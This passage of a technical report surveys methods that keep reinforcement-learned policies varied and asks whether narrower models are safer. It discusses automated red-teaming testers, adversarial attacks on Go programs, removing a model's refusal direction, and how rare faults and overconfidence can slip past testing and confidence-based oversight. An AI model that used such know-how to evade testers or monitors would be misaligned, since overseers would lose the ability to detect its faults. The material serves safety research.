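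These breakdowns can happen without a loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues expect plasticity repairs to bring only small gains in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning involves few changes of task. A language model can stay at zero reward while its network can still learn, since GRPO gets no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. The ant received a reward at every time step, so its failure to recover is much stronger evidence of lost plasticity.

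## Methods that aim for several good solutions

Some methods aim for variety directly, because a stable training run can still produce a policy that finds only one good solution. These methods train toward a target distribution that contains several solutions, reward outputs for differing from one another, or keep a population of solutions.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in steps, such as a molecule from fragments. It aims to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), which introduced the method, every step carries a non-negative number called a flow. The flow arriving at a finished object must equal its reward, and at every unfinished state s the flow in must equal the flow out:

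Σ F(s′→s) = Σ F(s→s″)

At each step, the policy chooses an action with probability proportional to the flow along it. In Sinha and colleagues' grid, described earlier, more paths led to one of the two equally rewarded destinations, so a policy that chose among the paths at random would favour that one. In a GFlowNet, both destinations receive the same total flow however many paths lead to them, so the policy reaches each one half the time.

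A neural network estimates the flows, and training reduces the mismatches between inflow and outflow. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the resulting sampling probabilities are only approximately proportional to reward. The method's advantage over older random-search methods is that a trained network builds each sample in a single pass.

IPS-GRPO has the same target, so it has the same weakness when rewards are graded. In the earlier example of one outcome worth 1 and a hundred worth 0.1, cubing the rewards before training would raise the best outcome's probability from 9% to 91%. But it would also penalize near misses, making an outcome worth 0.9 only 73% as likely as one worth 1.

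### Filtering a base model

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train toward a different target, the filtered model described earlier, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning loses variety because of how it approximates this target, so they change the divergence that training minimizes.

Their method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current policy π and gives each one the reward

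(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

Here p is the filtered model, and α interpolates between forward KL (α = 0) and reverse KL (α = 1). The program caps the reward at 10 and subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same problem.

Suppose the filtered model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, but the policy has drifted to 0.98 and 0.01, with 0.01 left for wrong answers. The rewards are then:

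| α | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | 8.0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | 4.2 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0001 | 0.002 | −1 |

Near α = 1, the two correct answers earn almost the same reward, as in ordinary RLVR. At lower values of α, the rarer answer earns far more because the policy produces it less often than the target does. This correction works even when every sampled answer is correct, whereas GRPO makes no change in that case.

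Computing p requires the base model's accuracy on each problem, which the program estimates from four sampled answers. Using 128 answers gave no clear improvement.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. They tested it on 200 theorems with 256 attempts each. The last column measures how evenly the model used different proof commands:

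| | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Entropy of proof commands, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 2.04 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |

The model trained with GRPO proved 162 of the theorems at least once, the original model proved 173, and the model trained with α-DPG at its best setting proved 177. The drop under GRPO is fairly large, but α-DPG's four-theorem gain over the original model could be chance. Moving α from 0.96 to 0.97 lowered pass@256 from 86.0% to 81.5%, and such a small change in the objective is unlikely to explain the whole nine-theorem drop.

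Low α reduces precision. At α = 0.25, 38% of single attempts fail, compared with 30% for GRPO. Kruszewski and colleagues consider the higher failure rate harmless for theorem proving but more worrying if a developer used the method to make a model follow rules of behaviour. Training is also unstable at low α without the cap. Because the target comes from the base model, it gives more probability to the correct proofs that the base model was already more likely to produce.

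### Matching rewards within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, avoid estimating a distribution over all possible answers. Their method, DMPO, samples eight answers and defines a target over those eight alone:

p_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ exp(r_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. DMPO adds the average of (p_i − q_i)² to the GRPO loss, where q_i is the policy's preference among the eight.

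DMPO was tested on problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares each solution with that of a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. On problems stated in text, DMPO's average quality ratio was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems shown as pictures, DMPO averaged 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL, which adapts GFlowNets to language models. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO scored 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%.

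Wider exploration should produce better solutions, but the quality ratio doesn't count distinct solutions, so these results don't show that DMPO finds more of them. The argument that DMPO produces varied answers also has a gap. DMPO computes q_i from the average log-probability per token to avoid penalizing long answers. Li and colleagues claim that a perfect match would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/τ), but this doesn't follow when q_i is based on averages. If two 400-token answers have rewards that differ by 0.1, and τ = 1, a perfect match requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 0.1 per token, or 40 nats in total. The better answer would then be about 10¹⁷ times as likely as the other, when the target ratio is only 1.1.

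DMPO also needs at least one valid solution in the group. If all eight answers are invalid, the target has nothing useful to preserve.

### Image generators trained on a reward

Explicit rewards for difference are common in work on image generators, where collapse is easy to see. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that generators trained with GRPO on a model of human preferences repeatedly produce nearly the same face, pose and camera angle. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls this preference mode collapse and describes DivGenBench, a benchmark built to measure it.

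The reward model scores one image at a time. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the share w_k of each kind of image changes at the rate

dw_k/dt = w_k (r̄_k − r̄)

where r̄_k is the average reward for that kind and r̄ the overall average. If two compositions start equally common and one scores 0.01 higher, it is 2.7 times as common after 100 units of time and about 150 times as common after 500. A slight bias in the reward model is therefore enough to remove a perfectly good composition.

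DiverseGRPO generates N images for the same caption, measures how different each pair looks, and groups similar images into clusters. An image in a cluster of size n gets a bonus proportional to √(N/n). With 16 images in clusters of 12, 3 and 1, the bonuses are in the ratio 1.2 to 2.3 to 4.

The method also changes the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original. These generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity, yet the usual penalty is weakest in those steps because its formula divides by the noise variance. They drop this division for the first four steps and remove the penalty from the rest.

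Across three combinations of generator and reward model, the average visual distance between images was 14% to 19% higher than with GRPO, at about the same quality. However, the GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, because the penalty slowed its improvement in quality. Adding any penalty might therefore have produced some of the gain. Diversity still declined during training, but more slowly.

The bonus doesn't depend on quality, so a malformed image that is alone in its cluster gets the largest bonus. The reward model has to score that image low enough to offset it.

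### Rewarding different answers in text

DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), uses a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four answers are equivalent, each of those two differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3. DARLING multiplies this score by the answer's quality score, so an unusual answer with zero quality gets no reward.

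Multiplying quality by diversity can still favour a wrong answer if the quality score gives partial credit. Suppose that three of four answers are correct and equivalent, with a quality of 1, and the fourth is wrong, with a quality of 0.4. If the diversity scores are 1/3 for each correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, each correct answer gets a reward of 1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.33, while the wrong one gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. With an exact checker, the wrong answer would have a quality of zero and get no reward.

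Mode-conditioned training avoids this conflict by letting the user choose when to ask for variety. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a separate model on each of two search strategies for Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, and divided the attempts between the two models. Pass@1024 rose by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles chosen to be hard for one of the strategies, while pass@1 stayed the same or fell slightly.

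*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method for getting several modes from one model. MoDA puts a role number from 1 to 6 in the prompt and generates an answer under each number. Each answer receives a quality reward, plus a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five. The bonus applies only if the answer's quality passes a threshold, which MoDA sets using five answers from the original model. Without a role number, the model answers normally.

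For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, embedding diversity on open-ended requests rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, measured without role numbers, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The paper also retrained DARLING in two ways. One version reached a diversity of 0.19 and an accuracy of 62.7%, and the other reached 0.20 and 57.9%. These results may not show DARLING at its best, because they come from a paper on a competing method.

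MoDA's gains were uneven. When the task was to propose future scientific papers, diversity rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. With reasoning switched on, diversity on one creative-writing benchmark tripled, but quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

### Satisfying the score with superficial differences

A diversity reward counts only the differences that its similarity measure detects, and a policy will learn whichever of these are easiest to produce. It can raise an n-gram score by using synonyms, or an embedding score by adding irrelevant details or repeating the same idea in another language. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that its models mixed languages when training didn't penalize this. The version trained with a reward for diversity alone got the highest diversity scores, but its accuracy fell sharply when it answered under the role numbers.

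The formula used to measure diversity also matters. Suppose six answers consist of three copies of one idea and three of another, with a distance of 1 between the ideas. Each answer's average distance from the other five is 0.6, which suggests variety, but its distance from the nearest one is 0, which reveals the duplicates. MoDA therefore uses the nearest distance.

Even this can miss a shared pattern. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The MoDA model named six different books under its six roles, but four of the titles look like variations on a phrase, since three began with "The Night" and the fourth was *The Midnight Library*.

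### Keeping a population

Another approach stores many solutions separately, so that improving one can't erase another. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites (2015) is the standard example of quality-diversity search. A developer chooses features that describe a behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored solution at random and change it slightly.
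2. Test the new solution and measure its features.
3. Find the grid cell that matches those features.
4. Store the new solution if the cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used this method to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk. The features were the fractions of time that each leg touched the ground. With five levels for each leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000. After damage to a leg, the robot searched these gaits and found one that worked, all in under two minutes.

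The developer has to know in advance which differences matter, and the grid grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five levels each would need almost 10 million cells. The search also keeps the best solution in every cell, even when all the solutions in that cell are bad.

Skill discovery learns the differences instead. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave a policy a random skill number z and trained a second network to guess z from the states s that the policy visited. The policy's reward was

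log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q is the guesser's probability for the true number and p is the probability of drawing it. With four equally likely skills, the reward is zero if the guesser is guessing at random and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is certain. Simulated robots learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips without any reward for a task. But four skills that stand still in four slightly different places can earn the same maximum, so this method is also open to superficial differences.

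In competitive games, a policy that trains only against its latest opponent may cycle through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A league keeps earlier policies as opponents. Against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors, no move has an advantage, so a policy can't improve by switching to the move that beats the latest opponent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the video game StarCraft II, used a league that also included "exploiters", which were trained to find weaknesses in the main players. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Although the league as a whole was varied, any one member could still play narrowly. Training many strong players also takes a lot of computation.

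### Automated safety testers

Developers can train one language model, the tester, to write prompts that make another misbehave, using a classifier to score the replies. If the tester is rewarded only for succeeding, it tends to repeat whatever worked first. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the most heavily optimized tester got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but most of its questions contained the same word.

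The success rate is a poor measure of a tester. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses. Tester A succeeds 90% of the time, but always through the same weakness. Tester B succeeds 30% of the time, spread evenly over all ten. In 100 attempts, A finds one weakness and B finds nine or ten.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, gave their tester extra rewards for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning. It found a wider range of successful prompts, including some that worked on a chat model trained to avoid toxic replies. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming, using a grid of risk categories and attack styles. Mode collapse has remained a problem since then. *Forty Shades of Blue* cites a 2026 study of automated red-teaming as evidence that it reduces exploration.

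Novelty rewards can mislead testers too. A tester may reword one attack in many ways, or drift towards strange text that the classifier wrongly marks as harmful. Developers therefore need to check the replies and group successful attacks by the weakness they exploit.

### What each method needs

| Method | Source of quality scores | What counts as different | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
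| GFlowNet | a non-negative reward | different finished objects | learning the flows |
| α-DPG | an exact checker | different texts | the base model's probability for each answer |
| DMPO | an exact, preferably graded, checker | different texts | very little |
| DARLING | a reward model or checker | a classifier's judgement of meaning | comparing pairs of answers |
| DiverseGRPO | a reward model | visual distance | comparing and clustering images |
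| MoDA | a reward model | embedding distance | scoring reference answers and comparing new ones |
| MAP-Elites | a test of each solution | features the developer chooses | a very large number of tests |
| Skill discovery | none | whether a network can tell the skills apart | training that network |
| League | the results of games | separately trained players | training and storing many players |

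α-DPG and DMPO need no similarity measure, which protects them from superficial differences in one sense, since they pay no bonus for looking unusual. But they treat two wordings of the same proof as different answers, so a developer who wants different proofs still needs a way to tell them apart.

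## Whether a narrower policy is safer

Methods that preserve variety usually reduce accuracy, require more computation, or do both, and a developer concerned with safety may not want all the variety they preserve. Some of what training removes is insults, dangerous instructions and wild guesses. A system that does the same acceptable thing every time is also easier to specify and test than one whose behavior varies.

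### What developers gain from narrowing

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which should make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose a reference model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 100 requests, and the reward model scores harmful replies 1 point below harmless ones. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives a harmful reply about once in 2.2 million requests.

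A predictable policy is also easier to inspect. If a policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, a tester needs only one sample to see it, whereas a harmful answer that appears only occasionally may take thousands of samples to find. But that one sample doesn't show how the policy responds to other prompts, and nobody can test every prompt that a language model might receive.

Critics of RLHF have cited janus's observations about text-davinci-002 as a warning sign. In one online discussion, a commenter replied that the loss of entropy was "clearly true and intentional" and asked for either a detailed argument or direct evidence that it was dangerous. That request is reasonable, because successful training against harmful outputs would reduce entropy.

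### The worry about calibration

The critics worried mainly that a collapsed model is no longer calibrated to the world. A base model learns to predict text in roughly the proportions people write it. If developers train it to be more polite, they may also change whatever else the model associates with politeness, in ways they did not choose and can't easily foresee. This was a conjecture, and the critics offered little evidence that such side effects were dangerous. A model that faithfully predicts internet text isn't safe by default either, since people also write scams and threats.

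A more limited version of the worry is easier to demonstrate. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Suppose a large set of questions look alike to the model, and answer A is right for 80% of them and answer B for the rest. A calibrated model would give A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 20%. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

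If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the odds in favour of A rise from 4 to 4 × exp(6), or about 1,600. The model now answers A more than 99.9% of the time and is right almost 80% of the time. Its answers have improved, but its probabilities no longer indicate how likely each answer is to be right.

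*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* accepts that RLHF models are poorly calibrated, but gives no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning does. Poor calibration also doesn't prove that a model has lost the underlying information, because a model can describe a distribution that it fails to sample from, as Jang and colleagues' GPT-4o experiments showed. The practical danger is that a person or program will treat the sampling probabilities as a measure of confidence.

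### A safer model with a fault that is harder to find

Training can make a model safer while making its remaining faults harder to find. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 uses. A tester who takes 300 independent samples has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. If further training cuts the frequency to 1 in 100,000, the expected number of harmful cases over ten million uses falls from 10,000 to 100, but the tester's chance of seeing one falls to 0.3%.

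The value of this trade depends on how much testing the developer does. Suppose that the developer completely fixes any fault that appears in testing and otherwise releases the model as it is. With a fault frequency of p, n test samples and N uses, the expected number of harmful cases after release is

N × p × (1 − p)^n

For ten million uses, this gives:

| Test samples | Fault in 1 of 1,000 uses | Fault in 1 of 100,000 uses |
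|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7,400 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 5 |

With fewer than about 4,650 test samples, the rarer fault does less expected harm. With more, the more common fault does less, because testing almost always catches it. With n samples, the fault that does the most expected harm has a frequency of about 1/n, which is rare enough to escape testing fairly often but common enough to cause many failures afterwards.

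This calculation overstates how well testing works. Developers can't always fix a fault completely, and test prompts may not resemble real use. For example, a fault might occur every time someone makes a particular kind of request, and never otherwise. If the test set has no such request, extra samples will not reveal the fault. But a targeted search can find a rare fault much faster than random sampling, and automated safety testers are built to do this.

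A developer can also test a checkpoint saved before the policy's final narrowing. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 samples from that checkpoint, testers know to look for it in the finished model.

### When conditions change

If a maze has two equally short routes to the goal and one becomes blocked after training, a policy that always takes that route will never reach the goal. A policy that picks a route at random on each attempt will reach it half the time, and has a 97% chance of reaching it at least once in five attempts.

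Variety helps less when a policy gets only one attempt. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on either route, both policies reach the goal half the time. The narrow policy always fails if the obstacle is on its route and always succeeds otherwise. The varied policy has an even chance wherever the obstacle is, so its worst case is better.

A policy that can observe the obstacle may not need random variety. It can always take the left route when that route is clear and the right route when it isn't. Such a policy has zero entropy in every situation and still copes with the change. Kirk and colleagues' results with RLHF models also suggest that low variety and good generalisation can go together.

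Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds an entropy bonus to the return, comes with formal results about robustness. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that the policy it produces is also the one with the best worst case over a particular set of reward functions. For a single choice with an entropy bonus of strength α, the result comes from this identity:

E_π[r(a)] + α H(π) = min over q of E_π[r(a) − α log q(a)]

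Here q is any probability distribution over the options. An adversary who saw the policy π and then chose q to make the altered rewards as unhelpful as possible would choose q = π, which adds least to the rewards of the options that the policy uses most.

The identity also limits how much a policy can lose if the reward for each option falls by an amount d(a):

E_π[d(a)] ≤ α log Σ exp(d(a)/α) − α H(π)

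In the maze, arriving earns a reward of 1, so blocking a route reduces its reward by 1 and leaves the other unchanged. For a policy that splits evenly between the routes, the bound limits the expected loss to 0.93 at α = 0.1 and 0.62 at α = 1, while the actual loss is 0.5. For a policy that always takes one route, H is zero and the bound does not rule out losing the entire reward. The guarantee is therefore stronger for the varied policy, but it is weak at the low values of α that developers tend to use.

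*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends this reasoning to changes in the environment itself, such as an action that starts to lead somewhere else. In place of the ordinary reward, the derivation uses

(1/T) log r(s, a) − log p(a, s′|s)

at each step, where T is the number of steps and p(a, s′|s) is the probability of the action and the next state together. The rewards have to be positive, because the formula takes their logarithm. The bonus also covers randomness in the environment as well as in the policy, so this isn't quite the usual maximum-entropy objective.

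Dividing by T gives variety a lot of weight. In a task with 100 steps, doubling the reward for one step adds only 0.007 to this objective, but choosing evenly between two actions adds 0.69. A policy that maximizes the objective would often be more random than a developer would want. The proof also covers only some robustness problems. It doesn't show that a small bonus on token entropy makes a language model robust, because the bonus may only vary the model's wording.

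### When an opponent can choose the conditions

An opponent can look for a policy's weakness and exploit it in every game. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 80% of the time and each of the other moves 10% of the time. An opponent who always plays paper wins 80% of the games and loses 10%. Against a player who chooses each move with equal probability, no strategy wins more often than it loses on average.

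The same danger exists for systems that play far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies to attack KataGo, a leading Go program. The attackers won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

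Narrow self-play may have contributed to KataGo's weakness, but the attack doesn't show that it is the main cause. KataGo learned largely by playing against itself, and two copies of a strong program may rarely reach the strange positions that an attacker aims for, which would leave the program with little experience of them. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, so adding some of the missing experience was not enough to remove it. The network might also evaluate such positions poorly however many of them it trains on.

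Go also differs from rock-paper-scissors in that a perfect player could be completely predictable. Both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, so an opponent who knew a perfect player's next move still could not beat it. KataGo lost because it misjudged certain positions, and random moves alone would not correct that. A policy can therefore be excellent in the situations it usually meets and still fail reliably in ones that an attacker can create.

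### Overconfidence after entropy collapse

A narrow model's mistakes can also be harder to notice. Jin and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct and incorrect answers. Before GRPO training, the model generally gave correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

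A repeat of the comparison used entropy bonuses of different strengths, including a negative one (α = −0.001) that rewarded the model for losing entropy. Overconfidence was worst with the negative bonus, followed by plain GRPO, then bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002. The severity of entropy collapse followed a similar order.

Jin and colleagues changed the entropy bonus deliberately, so their result is better evidence than a correlation between unrelated models. But the bonus changes more than entropy, so other explanations are possible, and they claim only a potential correlation. Their test measures how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which is slightly different from calibration in the strict sense. A correct answer can also have a low probability because there are many ways to word it.

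The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers matters for oversight. Suppose a program accepts answers with an average token probability above 90% and sends the rest to a person. If training pushes most wrong answers above 90%, the person will see few of them. Raising the threshold can correct for a general rise in confidence, but it can't restore the gap. Yu, Li and Wu's comparison of correct and incorrect answers showed that some of this gap survives training.

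### Defaults that override context

A narrow default is often useful. If a user asks for a recipe and says nothing about diet, an assistant may reasonably suggest one with meat. It becomes a problem if the assistant suggests the same recipe after the user has said they are vegan. Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, in which the model also stops following instructions to adopt another.

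They tested both with everyday decisions that involve cultural values. Each question offered two reasonable actions, one for each side of a value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each side of six values, they used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour that side. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF. The test questions were new to the models, and some concerned work or family, topics absent from the training data.

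After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the fine-tuned models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, as intended. But they also became steadily worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, which they had been good at before. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline worse.

Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in free text, though this ability also declined with more training. A multiple-choice test alone would therefore have shown the loss before it affected free text, while a free-text test alone would have shown it too late to warn about multiple-choice uses.

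Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions. They showed each model a description of one side and asked which of the two actions matched it. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed this test. A smaller set of questions were consistent with the model knowing the matching answer and declining to give it.

This matters for safety because a developer may want a model to refuse to act on some perspectives. A model that recognizes a harmful principle and declines to act on it still has the information it needs to make that judgement. If a model can no longer tell which action a principle requires, it may also fail when a user or operator has a legitimate reason to change its default.

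Dierking and colleagues repaired the final Llama-3.1 checkpoints, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, by training them only on recognition questions. After a small number of updates, both scores were above 90% on the test questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. Even so, a developer may be able to keep a narrow default without losing the ability to override it.

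They also propose a way to keep the default itself from collapsing. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes departures from that target. If p(s) is the share of perspective s under ordinary RLHF and t(s) is its target share, the best policy uses it with probability proportional to

p(s)^(1−w) × t(s)^w

where w sets the strength of the target, from 0 to 1. Suppose that RLHF alone would produce 98% of one view and 2% of another, and the target is an even split. At w = 0.5, the shares become 87.5% and 12.5%. Within each perspective, the policy keeps the same mix of answers that RLHF would have produced.

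The practical version uses language models to judge which perspective each answer expresses, and applies the target to all relevant prompts together. A model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on half the prompts and the other on the rest. Dierking and colleagues tested the method in only two settings, where it moved the mix of perspectives closer to the target.

All of these experiments trained models on one side of a disagreement, which isolates the effect but may make it larger than training on mixed goals would. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, describe a one-sided policy that nobody set out to train. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ask simulated users five questions about how they liked things explained. GPT-4.1 then answered the user's problem, and the reward depended on how well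 that answer suited the user.

On one medical problem, the trained model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of these matched anything the users wanted. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference, and the model did not change its approach.

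Bose and colleagues measured how often the next question changed when two users had answered the same question differently. They scored the final answers from 0% for a generic answer to 100% for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The "average user" row shows answers written for typical preferences, without asking anything:

| | Medical: next question changes | Medical: score | Competition maths: next question changes | Competition maths: score |
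|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17% | 22% | 29% | 29% |
| After GRPO | 21% | 71% | 0% | 76% |
| Average user, no questions | – | 73% | – | 74% |

On the mathematics problems, GRPO more than doubled the score even though it removed all adaptation to the user. It did not reduce adaptation on the medical problems as a whole, so the eight identical openings are not typical of them. In both subjects, the trained questioner did about as well as a system that asked no questions and assumed average preferences.

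Bose and colleagues call this policy collapse, but in this report's terms it is closer to mode collapse across contexts, because the policy's reward rose while its questions came to depend less on the user, or not at all. They attribute this to the reward, which arrives only after the whole conversation and doesn't show which question helped. A fixed set of questions that does adequately on average is then much easier to learn than how to choose each question based on the user's replies.

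The results of their own method support this diagnosis. The method learns from complete preference profiles which preferences often occur together, and picks each question to reduce uncertainty about the user. It has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the language model. It changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases and scored between 77% and 87% across four subjects. But the users were simulated and answered consistently. Bose and colleagues had also removed the most common preferences from the benchmark, which makes a fixed list of questions less useful than it might be in practice.

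### Correcting a narrow policy

Developers sometimes find a problem after training and need to retrain the policy, but reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only the behaviour that the policy samples. If each update uses 512 groups of 16 samples, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per sample appears about once in 122 updates. At a probability of 1%, it would appear in about 76 of the 512 groups in each update.

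Penalizing the unwanted behaviour doesn't solve this problem. When training penalizes a sampled option in a softmax policy, the logit of every other option j rises by

Δz_j = η |A| p_j

where η is the learning rate, A is the negative advantage and p_j is the option's current probability. Suppose that the unwanted default has a probability of 0.99, a second unwanted behaviour 0.009, and the desired one 0.000001. The second unwanted behaviour's logit rises 9,000 times as much as the desired one's. The policy will probably replace one bad habit with another long before it finds the right behaviour.

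Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the desired behaviour, because the developer supplies examples of it. In Dierking and colleagues' recognition training, a few updates of this kind brought back an ability that had almost vanished from a model's answers. A narrow policy is hard to correct by reinforcement alone, but it isn't necessarily permanent. Correction is harder if nobody can write good examples, or if the network has also lost its ability to learn because of long training.

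Rare behaviours are hard to reinforce, which hinders learning good ones but also protects against harmful ones. If a flawed reward favours a harmful behaviour that the policy produces once in a million attempts, training may run for a long time before the policy samples it. Strong enough optimisation can overcome this protection, as it did with the over-optimised summariser.

### Which behaviour survives

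Safety training doesn't narrow every model. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to predict people's answers to questions in a survey from Taiwan's 2024 elections. The models saw each person's answers to 28 other questions, some demographic details and the overall distribution of answers. The researchers then repeated the test after removing the models' safety alignment by deleting an internal direction associated with refusing requests.

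They measured variety as the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones, so a value below 1 means that the predictions are too narrow:

| | Variety, original | Variety, refusal direction removed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 51.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 52.1% | 52.0% |
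| Gemma3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 45.4% |

Removing the refusal direction made gpt-oss's outputs slightly more varied and those of the other two models less varied. If safety training always reduced variety, undoing part of it should have made all three more varied. The effect on accuracy also depended on the question. When the models predicted views on Taiwan's independence, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 28.2% to 18.6%, while Gemma3's rose from 12.0% to 18.5%.

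Deleting one direction, however, leaves most of the effects of post-training in place and can cause damage of its own. The altered models are therefore not base models, and the comparison can't show how varied the models were before safety training. Narrow predictions also aren't always a sign of collapse. A conventional statistical model trained on the survey scored 0.72 for variety, probably because the most accurate prediction is often the same for everyone with a similar profile.

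Whether narrowing helps depends on which behaviour survives it. Suppose a coding model has two ways to write a login function. Both pass the developer's tests, but one has a security flaw that the tests miss, and the model writes that version 40% of the time. The two versions earn the same reward, so training that narrows the model could leave it writing the flawed version 3% of the time or 97% of the time. The sound version starts with an advantage because it is more common, but luck in early samples could reverse that.

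The entropy is 0.13 nats in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine which one has occurred. Narrowing also makes the flaw harder to notice by comparing samples. Before training, a reviewer who looked at two samples would see one of each version 48% of the time and might ask why they differed. After training, the reviewer would see one of each only 6% of the time, whether the model mostly produced the sound version or the flawed one.

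## When many systems narrow in the same way

Similarity between systems is a separate risk from narrowness in any one of them, because people often rely on one system to catch another's mistakes. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of faults and that their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share of faults that both miss is

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% of faults when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% when the errors are identical. Adding more checkers may hardly help. For example, if the correlation of 0.5 arises because all checkers give the same verdict on half of the faults and err independently on the rest, a third checker lowers the share of faults that all of them miss only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of checkers can bring it below 5%.

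Mode collapse can make systems more alike or less alike. Two models that each answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time agree in 58% of cases. If both narrow to 97% A, they agree in 94%. If one narrows to 97% A and the other to 97% B, they agree in 6%.

### Shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

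| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
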